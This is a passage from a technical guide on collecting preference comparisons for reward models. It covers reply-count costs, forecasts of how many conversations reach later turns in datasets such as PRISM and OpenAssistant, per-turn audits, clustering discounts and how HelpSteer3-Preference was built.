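Let F be the cost of everything a sibling set needs whatever its size, mainly getting the user message and reading the conversation. Let c be the cost of each reply, including producing it, reading it and judging it. Adding a reply to an existing set costs about c and gives one more adjacent judgement. A new prompt with two replies costs F + 2c and gives one new comparison. The extra reply is the better buy if its adjacent judgement is worth more than

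c / (F + 2c)

of a comparison from a new prompt. This threshold is always below one half. If F is three minutes and c is one minute, it is 20%. If people write the replies and each takes ten minutes, it rises to 43%. In OpenAssistant's design, an extra reply adds four tasks and a new pair takes 15, so the threshold is 27%.

The threshold can be much lower at a later turn. In OpenAssistant's design, a new conversation takes 45 tasks to produce a comparison at turn 3. If the planner wants only turn-3 comparisons, an extra reply there has to be worth just 9% of a comparison from a new conversation. But the new conversation also produces comparisons at turns 1 and 2, and if those are equally useful, the threshold returns to 27%.

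The benefit of an extra reply is harder to estimate. InstructGPT's overfitting suggests that it adds much less than the number of implied comparisons would indicate, but that experiment didn't compare extra replies with extra prompts. A team that already has ranked sets of four can make the comparison itself by training one reward model on complete sets and another on two randomly chosen replies from each of a larger number of prompts, then testing both on new prompts. With F at three minutes and c at one, ranking 5,000 sets of four takes as long as ranking 7,000 pairs.

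Without such a test, three or four replies is a reasonable choice when models write the replies, the conversation is already long and the replies really differ. A new prompt is probably worth more than another reply when user messages are cheap, such as those from existing chat logs, or when the extra reply would mostly repeat the earlier ones. Nine replies are hard to justify in either case, because many replies ranked next to each other would be so similar that annotators could barely tell which was better.

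## Forecasting how many conversations reach later turns

The counts so far hold only if every conversation reaches its final turn. Real conversations often end earlier, so a planner who needs 1,000 comparisons at turn 5 has to start with far more than 1,000 opening messages.

### Why conversations end early

Conversations fail to reach later turns for four main reasons. A tree can reach its message limit while it is still shallow. People can choose to stop contributing. A moderator can delete a message, which also removes every message below it because those messages have lost part of their history. The project can also close while some trees are still growing.

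| Cause | What the data look like | What confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Message limit | Many trees have exactly the same number of messages and end at the same turn | The limit stored in the settings |
| People stop | The number of conversations falls from turn to turn, with a pile at any required minimum, and the last sibling set is complete and ranked | Lengths vary even though nothing prevented another turn |
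| Deletion | Some messages have no parent, and some sibling sets have only one reply left | A deletion flag or a moderation log |
| Collection closes | Some user messages have no replies and some sibling sets have no ranking, mostly in the newest trees | Timestamps close to the end of the project |

When a sibling set has only one reply, a moderator may have deleted the other, or nobody may have written it yet. Timestamps help only if the project publishes enough data to distinguish these cases. In OpenAssistant, Kilcher and colleagues kept deleted messages in the database but did not export them for training, so a tree that lost messages can look like one that was always small. A project can avoid this by publishing the reason each branch ended, even if it withholds the deleted text.

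The planner can raise a message limit in the settings. The planner can also prevent unfinished trees fairly easily by ceasing to add new opening messages some time before the project closes. Persuading people to keep talking is harder, and may take a required minimum number of turns or payment for each turn.

### Multiplying the rates

Suppose a project starts with N opening messages. At turn i, each sibling set has b_i replies, and a share g_i of those replies lead to a complete sibling set at the next turn. Then

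expected sibling sets at turn t = N × (b_1 × g_1) × (b_2 × g_2) × … × (b_(t−1) × g_(t−1)).

If only one reply in each set can continue, each bracket equals the continuation rate, the share of conversations that go on to another turn. Starting with 1,000 conversations and continuation rates of 80%, 60% and 50%, the forecast is 800 sets at turn 2, 480 at turn 3 and 240 at turn 4.

For a finished collection, this formula is true by definition, because the rate from turn 3 to turn 4 is the number of sets at turn 4 divided by the number at turn 3. It becomes a forecast when the planner assumes that a new group of people, with new instructions, will continue conversations at the same rates.

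When several replies can continue, the number of sets can grow even though many conversations are dying. Take two replies per set, each with a 58% chance of leading to another set. Each set then produces 1.16 sets at the next turn on average, and 1,000 opening messages lead to about 1,810 sets at turn 5. To find how many of the opening messages still have a live branch, let s_t be the chance that a tree reaches turn t, with s_1 = 1. If replies continue independently of one another,

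s_(t+1) = 1 − (1 − g × s_t)^b.

This gives 62% at turn 5, so the 1,810 sets come from about 620 opening messages, and the other 380 or so trees ended earlier. If only one reply per set could continue, at the same 58% rate, the project would have 113 sets at turn 5, each from a different opening message.

### Hundreds of comparisons about one flat tyre

The gap between the two counts is largest when every reply continues. A tree with four replies per set and five full turns has 341 sibling sets, 256 of them at turn 5. If annotators rank all four replies in each set, their rankings yield 2,046 comparisons, of which 1,536 (75%) are at turn 5. These all descend from one opening message, so the tree is a poorer source of late-turn data than it would appear from a count of comparisons by turn.

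That tree takes 1,705 messages. If only one reply continued at each turn, a five-turn conversation would take 25 messages, so 1,705 messages would be enough for 68 conversations on different subjects, each with one turn-5 set.

Survey statisticians use a formula to compare clustered samples like these. If n observations from the same group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent observations. With a correlation of only 0.05, the 256 sets would be worth about 19 independent ones, and the 68 separate conversations would be worth more than the 256 sets at any correlation above about 0.01. The formula is for estimating an average, so it is only a rough guide to training a reward model. Even so, a forecast should report how many sibling sets each turn will have and how many opening messages those sets come from.

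### How long people kept talking in PRISM

PRISM is a good test of the forecast because its conversations never branch and its designers published detailed counts. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models in late 2023. They asked each participant for two conversations about anything, two about the participant's values and two about something controversial. Of the 1,500 recruits, 1,396 contributed conversations.

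At turn 1, participants wrote a message and saw replies from up to four randomly selected models. They rated each reply on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number. The highest-scoring model then handled the rest of the conversation, with ties broken at random. At every later turn, that model wrote two replies and the participant rated both.

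Participants had to complete at least two turns per conversation, with instructions to vary the length from two to ten turns. The dataset has 8,011 conversations, 27,172 rated turns and 68,371 scored replies. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns with a standard deviation of 1.6, and the longest had 22.

Kirk and colleagues report that two turns was the most common conversation length and that the number of conversations dropped sharply after the second turn. Almost all participants went further at least once, and only 74 stopped at two turns in every conversation, so a few reluctant participants don't account for the drop.

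The simplest forecast assumes that a conversation has the same chance, q, of continuing after each turn from the second onward. The expected number of turns beyond the required two is then q / (1 − q). PRISM's conversations averaged 1.39 extra turns, so q = 1.39 / 2.39, or about 0.58. Getting from turn 2 to turn 5 takes three continuations, so the model predicts that 0.58³, or about 20%, of conversations will reach turn 5.

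Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, reanalysed 7,463 conversations from the released PRISM data and found that 1,283 (17%) had at least five user turns. The constant rate predicts about 1,470, which is roughly 15% too many.

Part of this gap may come from how Tannenbaum selected the conversations. The analysis left out 488 conversations because the language flags did not mark every user message as English, and longer conversations have more messages that can fail this check. If every message were equally likely to fail, the filter would have removed about 11% of the conversations with five or more turns but only 6% overall. Adjusting for this raises the share reaching turn 5 to about 18%, which is still below the forecast.

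The constant rate also overestimates how much conversation length varies, giving a standard deviation of √q / (1 − q), or 1.8 turns, compared with the reported 1.6. Since the real conversations had the same average length but a smaller spread and fewer reaching turn 5 than the constant rate predicts, the continuation rate probably started above 0.58 and fell as conversations went on. The instruction to vary the length may have contributed by encouraging people to go past the minimum without giving them a reason to reach turn 6. The constant rate is good enough for a quick estimate up to turn 5, but a planner should use a separate rate for each turn when forecasting beyond that.

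### Carrying the rate over to another project

Tannenbaum warns that PRISM can't show how often people would continue naturally, because it required two turns. The same paper analyses 670 English conversations from a proprietary commercial collection, all with at least two user turns. Of these, 187 (28%) had five or more, which implies a continuation rate of about 0.65 per turn. These conversations were not a random sample of assistant use either. The forecast is sensitive to this rate, since raising it from 0.58 to 0.65 increases the expected number of conversations at turn 5 by about 40%.

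Another way to encourage longer conversations is to require a minimum time. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 of the original participants and had them talk with four models side by side for at least two minutes, then rank the whole conversations. The researchers expected about five turns in that time, but only 59% of the conversations had three or more user turns. Participants could divide their attention as they liked, and they wrote more to the model they ranked highest on average. The conversations that reach later turns are therefore not a random sample of those that started, and a collection that uses several models will probably have more late-turn data from the popular ones.

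A pilot is the best way to estimate the rate for a new project, but it needs to be reasonably large. With 200 conversations and PRISM's rules, the 95% confidence interval for a continuation rate of 0.58 is about 0.54 to 0.63. Cubing those rates gives a forecast that 16% to 25% of conversations will reach turn 5. The true uncertainty is larger because conversations from the same person tend to be similar.

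### Where PRISM's comparisons fall

Opening turns make up 29% of PRISM's rated turns but hold about 71% of the possible comparison pairs. Four replies make six pairs, so the 8,011 opening turns have at most 48,066 pairs. The other 19,161 turns have one pair each. The table's figures from turn 3 onward are forecasts from the constant rate.

| Turn | Conversations reaching it | Possible pairs | Share of all pairs |
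|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,011 | 48,066 | 71% |
| 2 | 8,011 | 8,011 | 12% |
| 3 | about 4,660 | about 4,660 | 7% |
| 4 | about 2,710 | about 2,710 | 4% |
| 5 | about 1,580 | about 1,580 | 2% |
| 6 and later | about 920 | about 2,200 | 3% |

The actual number of pairs at turn 1 is lower, because the software dropped any model that failed or took more than 30 seconds to answer. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, participants saw an average of 3.75 replies at turn 1, so about 2,000 replies were missing. That leaves between 42,000 and 44,000 pairs, depending on whether the failures were spread out or concentrated in the same conversations. Turn 1 still accounts for 69% or 70% of the total. The paper reports 57,900 pairs across all turns after excluding ties.

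Developers use the data this way. For example, *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) forms every possible pair at each PRISM turn, then filters them down to a benchmark of 16,705 pairs. Pooling all the pairs this way means training or testing mostly on opening messages, even though every conversation has at least two turns. The stricter count from the previous section, which uses three adjacent judgements for a set of four, lowers turn 1's maximum share to 56%.

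Most of this imbalance comes from the number of replies shown at each turn, and much less from attrition. Community Alignment has shorter conversations than PRISM, but its annotators chose among four replies at every turn. The English subset used in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* has about 17,800 conversations and 45,800 turns, or 2.6 turns per conversation. Every turn gives the same number of pairs, so turn 1 holds only 39% of them. If PRISM had also shown two replies at turn 1, opening turns would have held 29% of its pairs. A planner can therefore considerably increase the share of data from later turns by changing the number of replies, without needing longer conversations.

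### Higher scores, smaller differences

PRISM's later comparisons also differ from those at turn 1. Kirk and colleagues found that after turn 1 the average score rose and the gap between the best and worst replies' scores narrowed. They had expected this because both replies now came from the model the participant had liked best. The replies differed only because the model picks its words partly at random.

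The range also fell because there were fewer replies to compare, since the best and worst of four replies are usually further apart than the two replies in a pair. The fall therefore overstates how much more alike any two replies became. The people still talking at the later turns may also have been more satisfied, which would raise the average further.

Similar replies are harder for a reward model to learn from. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* reports that the performance of reward models trained on PRISM depended most on which language model had written each reply. The reward models favoured the style of some language models over others. When the same model had written both replies, they lacked this clue and did substantially worse, even on pairs they had seen in training.

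In PRISM, later turns differ from turn 1 in both history length and the source of the replies, so the dataset can't show whether people have weaker preferences late in a conversation. A project could separate the two effects by drawing replies from two different models at some later turns. This would probably also make the differences between replies clearer, though the conversation's tone might change halfway through.

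### Trees that OpenAssistant never grew

Of OpenAssistant's 66,497 trees, 52,159 (78%) contain only an opening message. These messages were still waiting in the project's lottery and nobody had been asked to answer them, so they aren't evidence of attrition. Treating the other 22% as a continuation rate would wrongly suggest that only about one conversation in five gets a reply.

A better starting point is the 14,338 trees that had left the lottery. Of these, 10,968 (76%) were complete. The other 3,370 contained about 16,900 messages, an average of five each, which is a little over half the target size. Even the 76% may be too high, because Kilcher and colleagues removed a tree from the dataset if reviewers found spam or unsuitable content in its opening message.

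Deletion has a larger effect at later turns because a message survives only if every message above it survives too. Suppose reviewers accept 95% of messages, independently of one another. A reply at depth 5 has five messages above it, so the chance that all six survive is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. A comparison at that depth also needs a second reply to survive, which lowers the chance to 0.95⁷, or about 70%.

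In general, a comparison between two replies at turn t needs 2t + 1 accepted messages.

| Share of messages accepted | Comparisons surviving at turn 1 | At turn 3 | At turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 93% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% | 70% | 57% |
| 90% | 73% | 48% | 31% |

The damage also depends on the shape of the tree. Suppose a moderator deletes reply A from the nine-message bicycle tree in which every reply continues. The tree loses four messages and two of its three comparisons, but the branch under B survives. If the nine messages instead form a single line through A, deleting A removes seven of them and all three comparisons, while deleting B removes only one message and one comparison.

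These losses occur only if messages are deleted after the tree has grown. A project can instead check each message before anyone replies to it and ask for a replacement if it fails. At 95% acceptance, this takes about 1.05 attempts per accepted message and wastes no later work, but it delays every step. A project can also keep poor-quality replies in the history and delete only the messages it can't publish.

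In practice, deletions tend to come in clusters. OpenAssistant's moderators could delete everything one user had written, and a few people had contributed a large share of the messages. Because volunteers worked on single messages, one person's messages could be spread across many trees, with other people's work below them. If each annotator instead conducts whole conversations, removing one annotator leaves everyone else's conversations intact.

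To account for both stopping and deletion, a planner can multiply the share of conversations that reach a turn by the share of comparisons at that turn that survive deletion. If people continue as they did in PRISM, 20% of conversations reach turn 5. If the project also deletes 5% of messages after the trees have grown, 57% of the two-reply comparisons at that turn survive, so 11% of conversations provide a comparison at turn 5. To collect 1,000 of these comparisons, the project would have to start about 8,900 conversations, compared with about 5,100 if it deleted nothing.

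### When nobody has to reply

Reply trees also form on social networks, where nobody assigns the next message. In *Fast Response or Silence*, Eziz (2026) studied the first week of Moltbook, a network on which only AI agents can post. Most comments never received a direct reply, and replies typically arrived within seconds. Discussions were usually star-shaped, with many comments on the original post and few exchanges below them. Reddit discussions from around the same time went substantially deeper.

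Eziz estimates the probability that a discussion reaches depth K by raising the reply rate to the power K − 1, which has the same form as the constant-rate forecast for PRISM. The reply rates from Moltbook do not transfer to annotation projects, because a project can require a second turn or pay someone to write it, and because Moltbook's post ranking or moderation may have contributed to the lack of replies.

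Eziz's method of measuring the reply rate is more useful to a planner. The analysis counted how many comments got a reply within five minutes or an hour, and left out comments too recent to have had that much time. A project that is still running can do the same by calculating its continuation rate only from sibling sets at least a week old, for example. Including the newest sets, which nobody has had time to continue, would make people seem more likely to stop than they are.

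## Checking how many usable comparisons a dataset holds at each turn

Once a dataset has been collected, its owner can count the comparisons at each turn instead of forecasting them. The count should leave out ties and choices between two nearly identical replies. As with a forecast, it should also include the number of opening messages the comparisons come from.

### The audit in five steps

1. Work out the turn of every assistant reply by following the links up to the opening message. A reply at depth d belongs to turn (d + 1)/2. If the dataset stores each comparison as a separate row with its history, the turn is the number of user messages in the row.
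2. At each turn, count the sibling sets with at least two judged replies, then the pairs that those judgements imply.
3. Count the separate opening messages behind those sets, treating near-copies as one message.
4. Remove ties, pairs of nearly identical replies and pairs on which annotators disagreed. Record how many pairs each filter removes.
5. Count the opening messages again, using only the pairs that remain.

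The table shows the result for an invented dataset of 500 bicycle trees. Each set has two replies, every reply is continued, and the filters remove 20% of pairs at turn 1, 30% at turn 2 and 40% at turn 3.

| Turn | Sibling sets | Implied pairs | Opening messages | Usable pairs | Opening messages with a usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 700 | 455 |
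| 3 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 1,200 | 487 |

Turn 3 has three times as many usable pairs as turn 1, but they come from only slightly more opening messages.

OpenAssistant's first release has most of the fields an auditor needs. Each message has a parent, a tree, a role, and flags for deleted and machine-written text. Replies with siblings can also have a rank that merges the annotators' rankings. The release leaves out the individual rankings, so nobody can identify and remove the comparisons on which annotators disagreed. An auditor should leave the column for those disagreements blank, since a zero would suggest that annotators always agreed.

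Some judgements that look like comparisons don't belong in the count. Glaese and colleagues had raters choose between candidate user messages as well as assistant replies. They also added a randomly chosen, off-topic reply to each comparison to teach the reward model to penalise irrelevance. Pairs that include such a reply are easy to judge and cost nothing, so they would inflate the total. For Llama 3, annotators sometimes edited the winning reply, which turned one pair into a ranking of three. The extra pairs are real comparisons, but they should be listed separately because they compare a person's revision with a model's text.

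The count should also exclude votes on whole conversations. In *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), users chat with two anonymous models and can continue until they have a favourite. After the first turn, each model has its own earlier answers in its history, so a later vote doesn't compare two replies to the same conversation. The same applies to the rankings of whole conversations in PRISM-X.

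An auditor can find near-copies by adapting a method Meta used on other training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes grouping similar dialogues, going through each group from the best example down, and keeping a dialogue only if it was different enough from those already kept. The same procedure works on opening messages. For sibling replies, a similarity score for each pair is enough, though somebody should read a sample of pairs near the cut-off, because two replies can differ by only one number and yet one can be correct and the other wrong.

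If only one person judged each pair, the auditor can't measure agreement and has to rely on how strongly that person preferred the winner. Meta's annotators chose from four levels of preference, and for Llama 3 the company trained only on pairs in the top two. Bai and colleagues dropped only the weakest level, so the two cutoffs would give different numbers of usable comparisons from the same judgements.

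The filter also affects accuracy. *Llama 2* reports that Meta's helpfulness reward model, on its own test data, agreed with the annotator on 80.7% of pairs where one reply was "significantly better", but on only 54.7% where the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure. If later turns have more close pairs, a reward model will seem to get worse as conversations go on even if it handles long histories well. An auditor should therefore apply the same filter at every turn and report the mix of preference strengths that remains.

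### What the average length leaves out

Meta's reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3 summarise conversation length as an average. If s_t is the share of conversations that reach turn t, then

average length = 1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4 + …

Many sets of shares give the same average number of turns. The table shows three invented datasets, each with 1,000 conversations that average four turns.

| Conversation lengths | Reach turn 3 | Reach turn 5 | Reach turn 8 |
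|---|---|---|---|
| All have four turns | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% continue after every turn | 563 | 316 | 133 |
| 700 have one turn and 300 have eleven | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The average number of turns per conversation sets an upper limit on s_t, the share of conversations that reach turn t. Each of those conversations has at least t − 1 turns after the first, so s_t can't be more than (average − 1)/(t − 1). With an average of 3.9, up to 73% of conversations could reach turn 5, but it is also possible that none do.

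A stated minimum or maximum conversation length narrows the possible number of comparisons at each turn. Community Alignment has 90,256 conversations of two to four turns and 233,319 four-way choices. If every turn has one choice, the first two turns account for 180,512 of them, which leaves 52,807 for turns 3 and 4. Every conversation with a fourth turn also has a third, so turn 3 has between about 26,400 and 52,800 choices, and turn 4 has at most about 26,400. Counting the choices at each turn in the data files would give exact numbers.

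### Turn counts for public and private collections

In the table, "published" marks a figure taken directly from a paper, and "calculated" marks one worked out from published totals. Only the PRISM figure for turn 5 comes from counting conversations in the files, and it covers the 7,463 conversations that Tannenbaum selected.

| Collection | Average turns | Conversations that reach turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
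| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, 2022 | 3.0, published in *Llama 2* | At most 50%, calculated |
| Meta's data for Llama 2, 2023 | 3.9, published | At most 73%, calculated |
| Chatbot Arena, January 2024 | 1.3, published | At most 8%, calculated |
| PRISM, 2024 | 3.4, published | 17%, counted from the files |
| Meta's data for Llama 3, 2024 | 3.8, published | At most 70%, calculated |
| Community Alignment, 2025 | 2.6, calculated | None, because conversations had at most four turns |

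Most of these collections were made with assistants from 2022 to 2024, and people may hold longer conversations with current assistants.

Published average turn counts for the same dataset can disagree. *Llama 2* gives Anthropic's data an average of 3.0 turns, while Chiang and colleagues give 2.3. The higher figure is probably the average for whole conversations, and the lower one the average for the training examples made from them. If a four-turn conversation becomes four training examples, one for each comparison, the examples have one, two, three and four turns, or 2.5 on average. The token counts in *Llama 2* support this explanation. An average example from Anthropic's helpfulness data has 251.5 tokens (pieces of words), and one prompt with one reply has 106, so an example contains about 2.4 turns of text.

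Chiang and colleagues also list 338,704 conversations for this dataset, about twice the 166,353 comparisons reported in *Llama 2*. They probably counted the chosen and rejected versions of each conversation separately. At three or four comparisons per conversation, the actual number of conversations is roughly 40,000 to 55,000. An auditor who took 338,704 as the number of opening messages would overstate it at least sixfold.

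Bai and colleagues plotted the distribution of conversation lengths in a large held-out test set and the reward model's accuracy at each turn. Accuracy was somewhat higher at the first turn and nearly constant afterwards. This is reassuring for anyone with little data at later turns, but the model had trained on comparisons from throughout conversations, so the result doesn't show how accurate a model trained only on opening turns would be at later ones.

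Meta's data for Llama 2 has 1,418,091 comparisons. With one comparison per turn and an average of 3.9 turns per conversation, that is about 364,000 conversations. If the same share of conversations continued after every turn, about 111,000 would have reached turn 5, but the average is consistent with any number from zero to about 264,000. The average also varied over the 14 batches, from 4.4 turns in the first to 3.6 in the eighth and ninth and 4.3 in the last. Meta deliberately collected more multi-turn conversations as the project went on. The first batch had a high average but added little data, with only 5,561 comparisons compared with 249,356 in the last.

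Llama 3's conversations averaged 3.8 turns overall, but the average varied widely by subject. General English conversations averaged 4.1 turns and supplied 82% of comparisons. Coding averaged 3.2, multilingual conversations 1.8, and reasoning and tool use 1.6. At most 15% of the reasoning and tool-use conversations could have reached turn 5, leaving little data for training a reward model for long problem-solving sessions. The overall average seems to weight each subject by its number of comparisons, which favours subjects with long conversations. Weighting by the number of conversations would give about 3.5.

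Chiang and colleagues leave the average blank for OpenAssistant, and the dataset's download page gives total messages and trees but no counts by turn. Anyone can calculate these counts from the files using the first two steps of the audit. Judging by the nine-message shape in the published settings, there are probably few or no comparisons at turn 3.

An audit should also consider how developers will use the reward model. For example, when Glaese and colleagues trained Sparrow by having it talk to itself, they capped conversations at 12 statements, or six turns. A reward model used this way has to score replies as late as turn 6, so the audit should cover at least six turns.

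Recent releases haven't resolved the scarcity of later-turn comparisons. HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) has preferences only at the final turn of each conversation, so its count at turn 5 is the number of conversations that end there. PRISM-X (2026) adds no turn-level comparisons because its participants ranked whole conversations.

### How many comparisons a turn needs

The number a turn needs is easiest to calculate for testing. Suppose a team wants to know how often its reward model agrees with people at turn 5, and expects the answer to be about 70%. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus e, the number of independent comparisons is

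n = p(1 − p) × (1.96/e)².

With p = 0.7 and e = 0.03, this gives 0.21 × 4,268, or about 900 comparisons. A margin of 5 points requires about 320, and a margin of 10 points requires 81. To measure the difference in accuracy between two turns to within 3 points, the team needs about 1,800 comparisons at each turn, because both measurements are uncertain.

Test comparisons have to be set aside before training. Bai and colleagues normally held out 5% of their data, but they held out 35% when they needed better statistics to check whether the model's predicted probabilities were accurate. With 5% held out, a dataset needs 18,000 usable comparisons at a turn to have 900 in its test set. The team should hold out whole trees, since otherwise parts of the test conversations will also be in the reward model's training data.

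Large collections can also have too few comparisons at later turns. Meta held out 1,000 examples from each Llama 2 batch. If the same share of conversations continued after every turn, about 78 of those examples would be at turn 5, which is only enough to measure accuracy to within about 10 percentage points. Pooling all 14 batches would raise the number to about 1,100.

Training has no equally simple threshold. In both the Bai et al. and Llama 2 projects, accuracy was still rising as the teams added data. A turn with fewer than 900 usable comparisons can still contribute to training, but a team won't be able to measure precisely whether it helped.

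### Discounting comparisons from the same tree

The figure of 900 assumes that each comparison is independent. However, a reward model that misunderstands the subject of a tree will probably get several of its comparisons wrong. The formula for clustered samples from the previous section corrects for this by dividing the number of comparisons by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of comparisons from each tree and ρ is the correlation between them. The bicycle tree with every reply continued has seven comparisons. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 6 × 0.2 = 2.2, so the seven count as about 3.2 independent comparisons.

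| Comparisons from one tree | Worth if ρ = 0.05 | Worth if ρ = 0.2 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 15.4 | 4.7 | 2.0 |

However large the tree, it can never count for more than 1/ρ independent comparisons, which is five when ρ is 0.2.

For a test at a single turn, m should include only the comparisons at that turn. The bicycle tree has four comparisons at turn 3, equivalent to 2.5 independent ones at a correlation of 0.2. A team would need 360 of these trees, with 1,440 comparisons at turn 3, to match 900 independent comparisons. If only one reply continued at each turn, the team would need 900 conversations, but only one turn-3 comparison from each.

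When trees contribute unequal numbers of comparisons, the average is too small a value for m, and a few very large trees can make a dataset look much better than it is. The correct value is the sum of the squared counts per tree divided by the sum of the counts. Suppose that 90 opening messages each provide one comparison at turn 3, and another 10 provide 31 each. The average is four, which would make the 400 comparisons worth 250. The correct m is 24.25, which makes them worth only about 71.

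By this calculation, the 400, 700 and 1,200 usable pairs at turns 1, 2 and 3 of the audit's invented dataset are equivalent to about 400, 610 and 880 independent pairs. If the team tested on all of them, it could measure accuracy at each turn to within 4.5, 3.6 and 3.0 percentage points, respectively.

OpenAssistant's validation split has 4,401 messages, or about 490 trees of nine messages. If each tree had one comparison at turn 1 and two at turn 2, and ρ were again 0.2, the margin of error on accuracy would be about 4 points at turn 1 and 3 points at turn 2. About 45% of the messages in the full release are in English. If the validation split has a similar share, an English-only test of turn 2 would have a margin of nearly 5 points.

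The discount could matter in Sparrow's evaluation. Every conversation in its preference tests began with one of 200 messages. Raters judged 61% of 1,983 answers from one baseline model to be plausible and supported by evidence. The reported margin was 1.1 points for a 68% interval, which is the margin for independent answers, but there were about ten answers per opening message. If answers that shared an opening message had a correlation of 0.2, the margin should be about 1.8 points.

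The value of 0.2 is an assumption in all these examples, not a measurement. A team can estimate ρ for its own test set by recording whether the reward model gets each comparison right, then taking pairs of comparisons from the same tree:

ρ = (share of pairs with both right − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

At 70% accuracy, two independent comparisons would both be right 49% of the time, and a correlation of 0.2 would raise this to 53%. A few dozen trees aren't enough to detect such a small difference reliably. The result also applies only to that reward model's errors and may vary by turn.

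Comparisons made by the same person can also be related. Bai and colleagues found early on that about 20 crowdworkers had produced roughly 80% of their data. In a random test set of 900 comparisons, each of these people would have made about 36. Even a correlation of 0.05 between one person's judgements would give a design effect of 2.75 for that part of the test set, so an audit should also count the annotators who contributed at each turn.

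### When a shared beginning helps

The design effect counts shared text only as a loss, but *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues that replies with a shared beginning can train a better reward model. The paper compares two ways of producing the replies to one prompt. In the chain design, a model writes each reply separately from start to finish. In the tree design, the model writes one reply, and software cuts it into segments. The software then returns to an earlier point and has the model finish the reply differently, repeating this until the tree is full. Two replies about the flat tyre might both begin by recommending a search for glass, but then one explains how to patch the tube and the other recommends replacing it. In both designs, the annotator compares randomly chosen pairs of replies.

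Their theory represents what the reward model has learned as a network of possible replies. Two replies are linked if an annotator compared them, or if the model's earlier training already relates their scores, for instance because they mean almost the same thing. For two replies that nobody compared, the reward model has to infer which is better through a path of links, and each link adds uncertainty. The better design has less uncertainty, on average, along the best path.

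Which design wins depends on how varied the task is and how much uncertainty remains between similar replies.

| Task | Similar replies still differ unpredictably | Uncertainty between similar replies is close to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Highly varied | Tree | Chain |
| Less varied | No difference | No difference |

A task counts as highly varied if the uncertainty within each group falls in proportion to M^−α, with α between 0 and 1, when its replies are sorted into M groups of similar ones. In less varied tasks, it falls much more slowly. Qiu and colleagues interpret the case that favours trees as learning a highly varied task from limited human data.

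These results describe how uncertainty shrinks as a dataset becomes very large, and they omit constant factors. With n comparisons, the tree's advantage is proportional to (log n)^(1−α) / log log n, which at 20,000 comparisons is about 1.4 when α is 0.5 but only 0.5 when α is 0.9. The theory therefore can't show that trees are better for a dataset of ordinary size, and the experiments are stronger evidence.

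Qiu and colleagues tested both designs on general conversation, school mathematics and dialogue summaries. For each task they built a tree dataset and a chain dataset of about 20,000 pairs, and used GPT-4 to label both. They trained a reward model on each dataset and used it to train an assistant. GPT-4 rated the assistant from the tree design better in 74% of conversations, 63% of mathematics answers and 58% of summaries, an average of 65%.

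GPT-4 both labelled the data and judged the results, so the win rates could partly reflect its own preferences. The mathematics problems have known answers, and on these the tree design raised accuracy from 36% to 51%, while the chain design raised it to 43%. The whole benefit is therefore unlikely to have come from matching GPT-4's preferences.

The tree design also reduced reading. Excluding the shared beginning, the average length to read per reply fell 21%, from 301 to 237. Part of this drop came from shorter replies, which averaged 274 even with the shared beginning included. An annotator who reads the beginning once and then both endings would save about 15%. The saving was 26% for conversation but almost none for summaries.

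Seven comparisons from one conversation tree may still be worth less than seven from separate conversations. Both of Qiu and colleagues' designs took several replies from each prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether it is better to collect many comparisons from a few prompts or a few from each of many prompts. InstructGPT's overfitting on comparisons from the same ranking is a reason to expect the second to do better. Qiu and colleagues' trees also branch within a single reply, whereas a conversation tree branches between messages, so sibling replies already share their entire history.

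Qiu and colleagues leave multi-turn dialogue to future work. They note that several companies' chat interfaces already branch when a user edits an earlier message, and suggest collecting preferences between any two points in such a tree. Many of these pairs would have different histories, so they wouldn't count as comparisons in the audit.

A team with enough data could test whether turn-3 comparisons are less useful for training when they share an opening message. It could train one reward model on four turn-3 comparisons from each of 1,000 opening messages and another on one from each of 4,000, then test both on new conversations. If the two performed equally well, the team could continue several branches from each opening message without losing much training value, though it would still need to apply the design effect to its test set.

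## Comparing the price with ranking only the final turn

Ranking only the final turn avoids attrition, because a team that needs comparisons at turn 5 can pick long existing conversations and cut them off there. However, each annotator has to read a whole history to make a single comparison, so the saving depends on how long reading takes compared with writing.

### How NVIDIA built HelpSteer3-Preference

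NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* took user messages from two public collections of ChatGPT conversations. The general and STEM prompts came from WildChat, which has about a million conversations and ends in April 2024. The coding and multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, which has about 90,000 conversations that users had chosen to share by April 2023.

The researchers discarded ChatGPT's replies from these conversations because they wanted no ChatGPT text in the data, as *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the project's written feedback, explains. The reason is partly legal. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), on an earlier dataset in the series, notes that several AI companies forbid customers to use model outputs to develop competing models. The 17 models that wrote the final replies also wrote a new assistant reply for each earlier turn. Annotators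 saw only the rewritten conversation, with at most 2,000 words of history.

Two different models then replied to the last user message, and annotators compared only those two replies. The only reason the researchers give is that they followed the earlier HelpSteer datasets, but each earlier turn also has just one reply, so there is nothing to compare it with.

The researchers collected three to five judgements on each pair and kept the three that agreed most. They dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3. If the three averaged about zero, they released the pair as a tie but didn't train on it.

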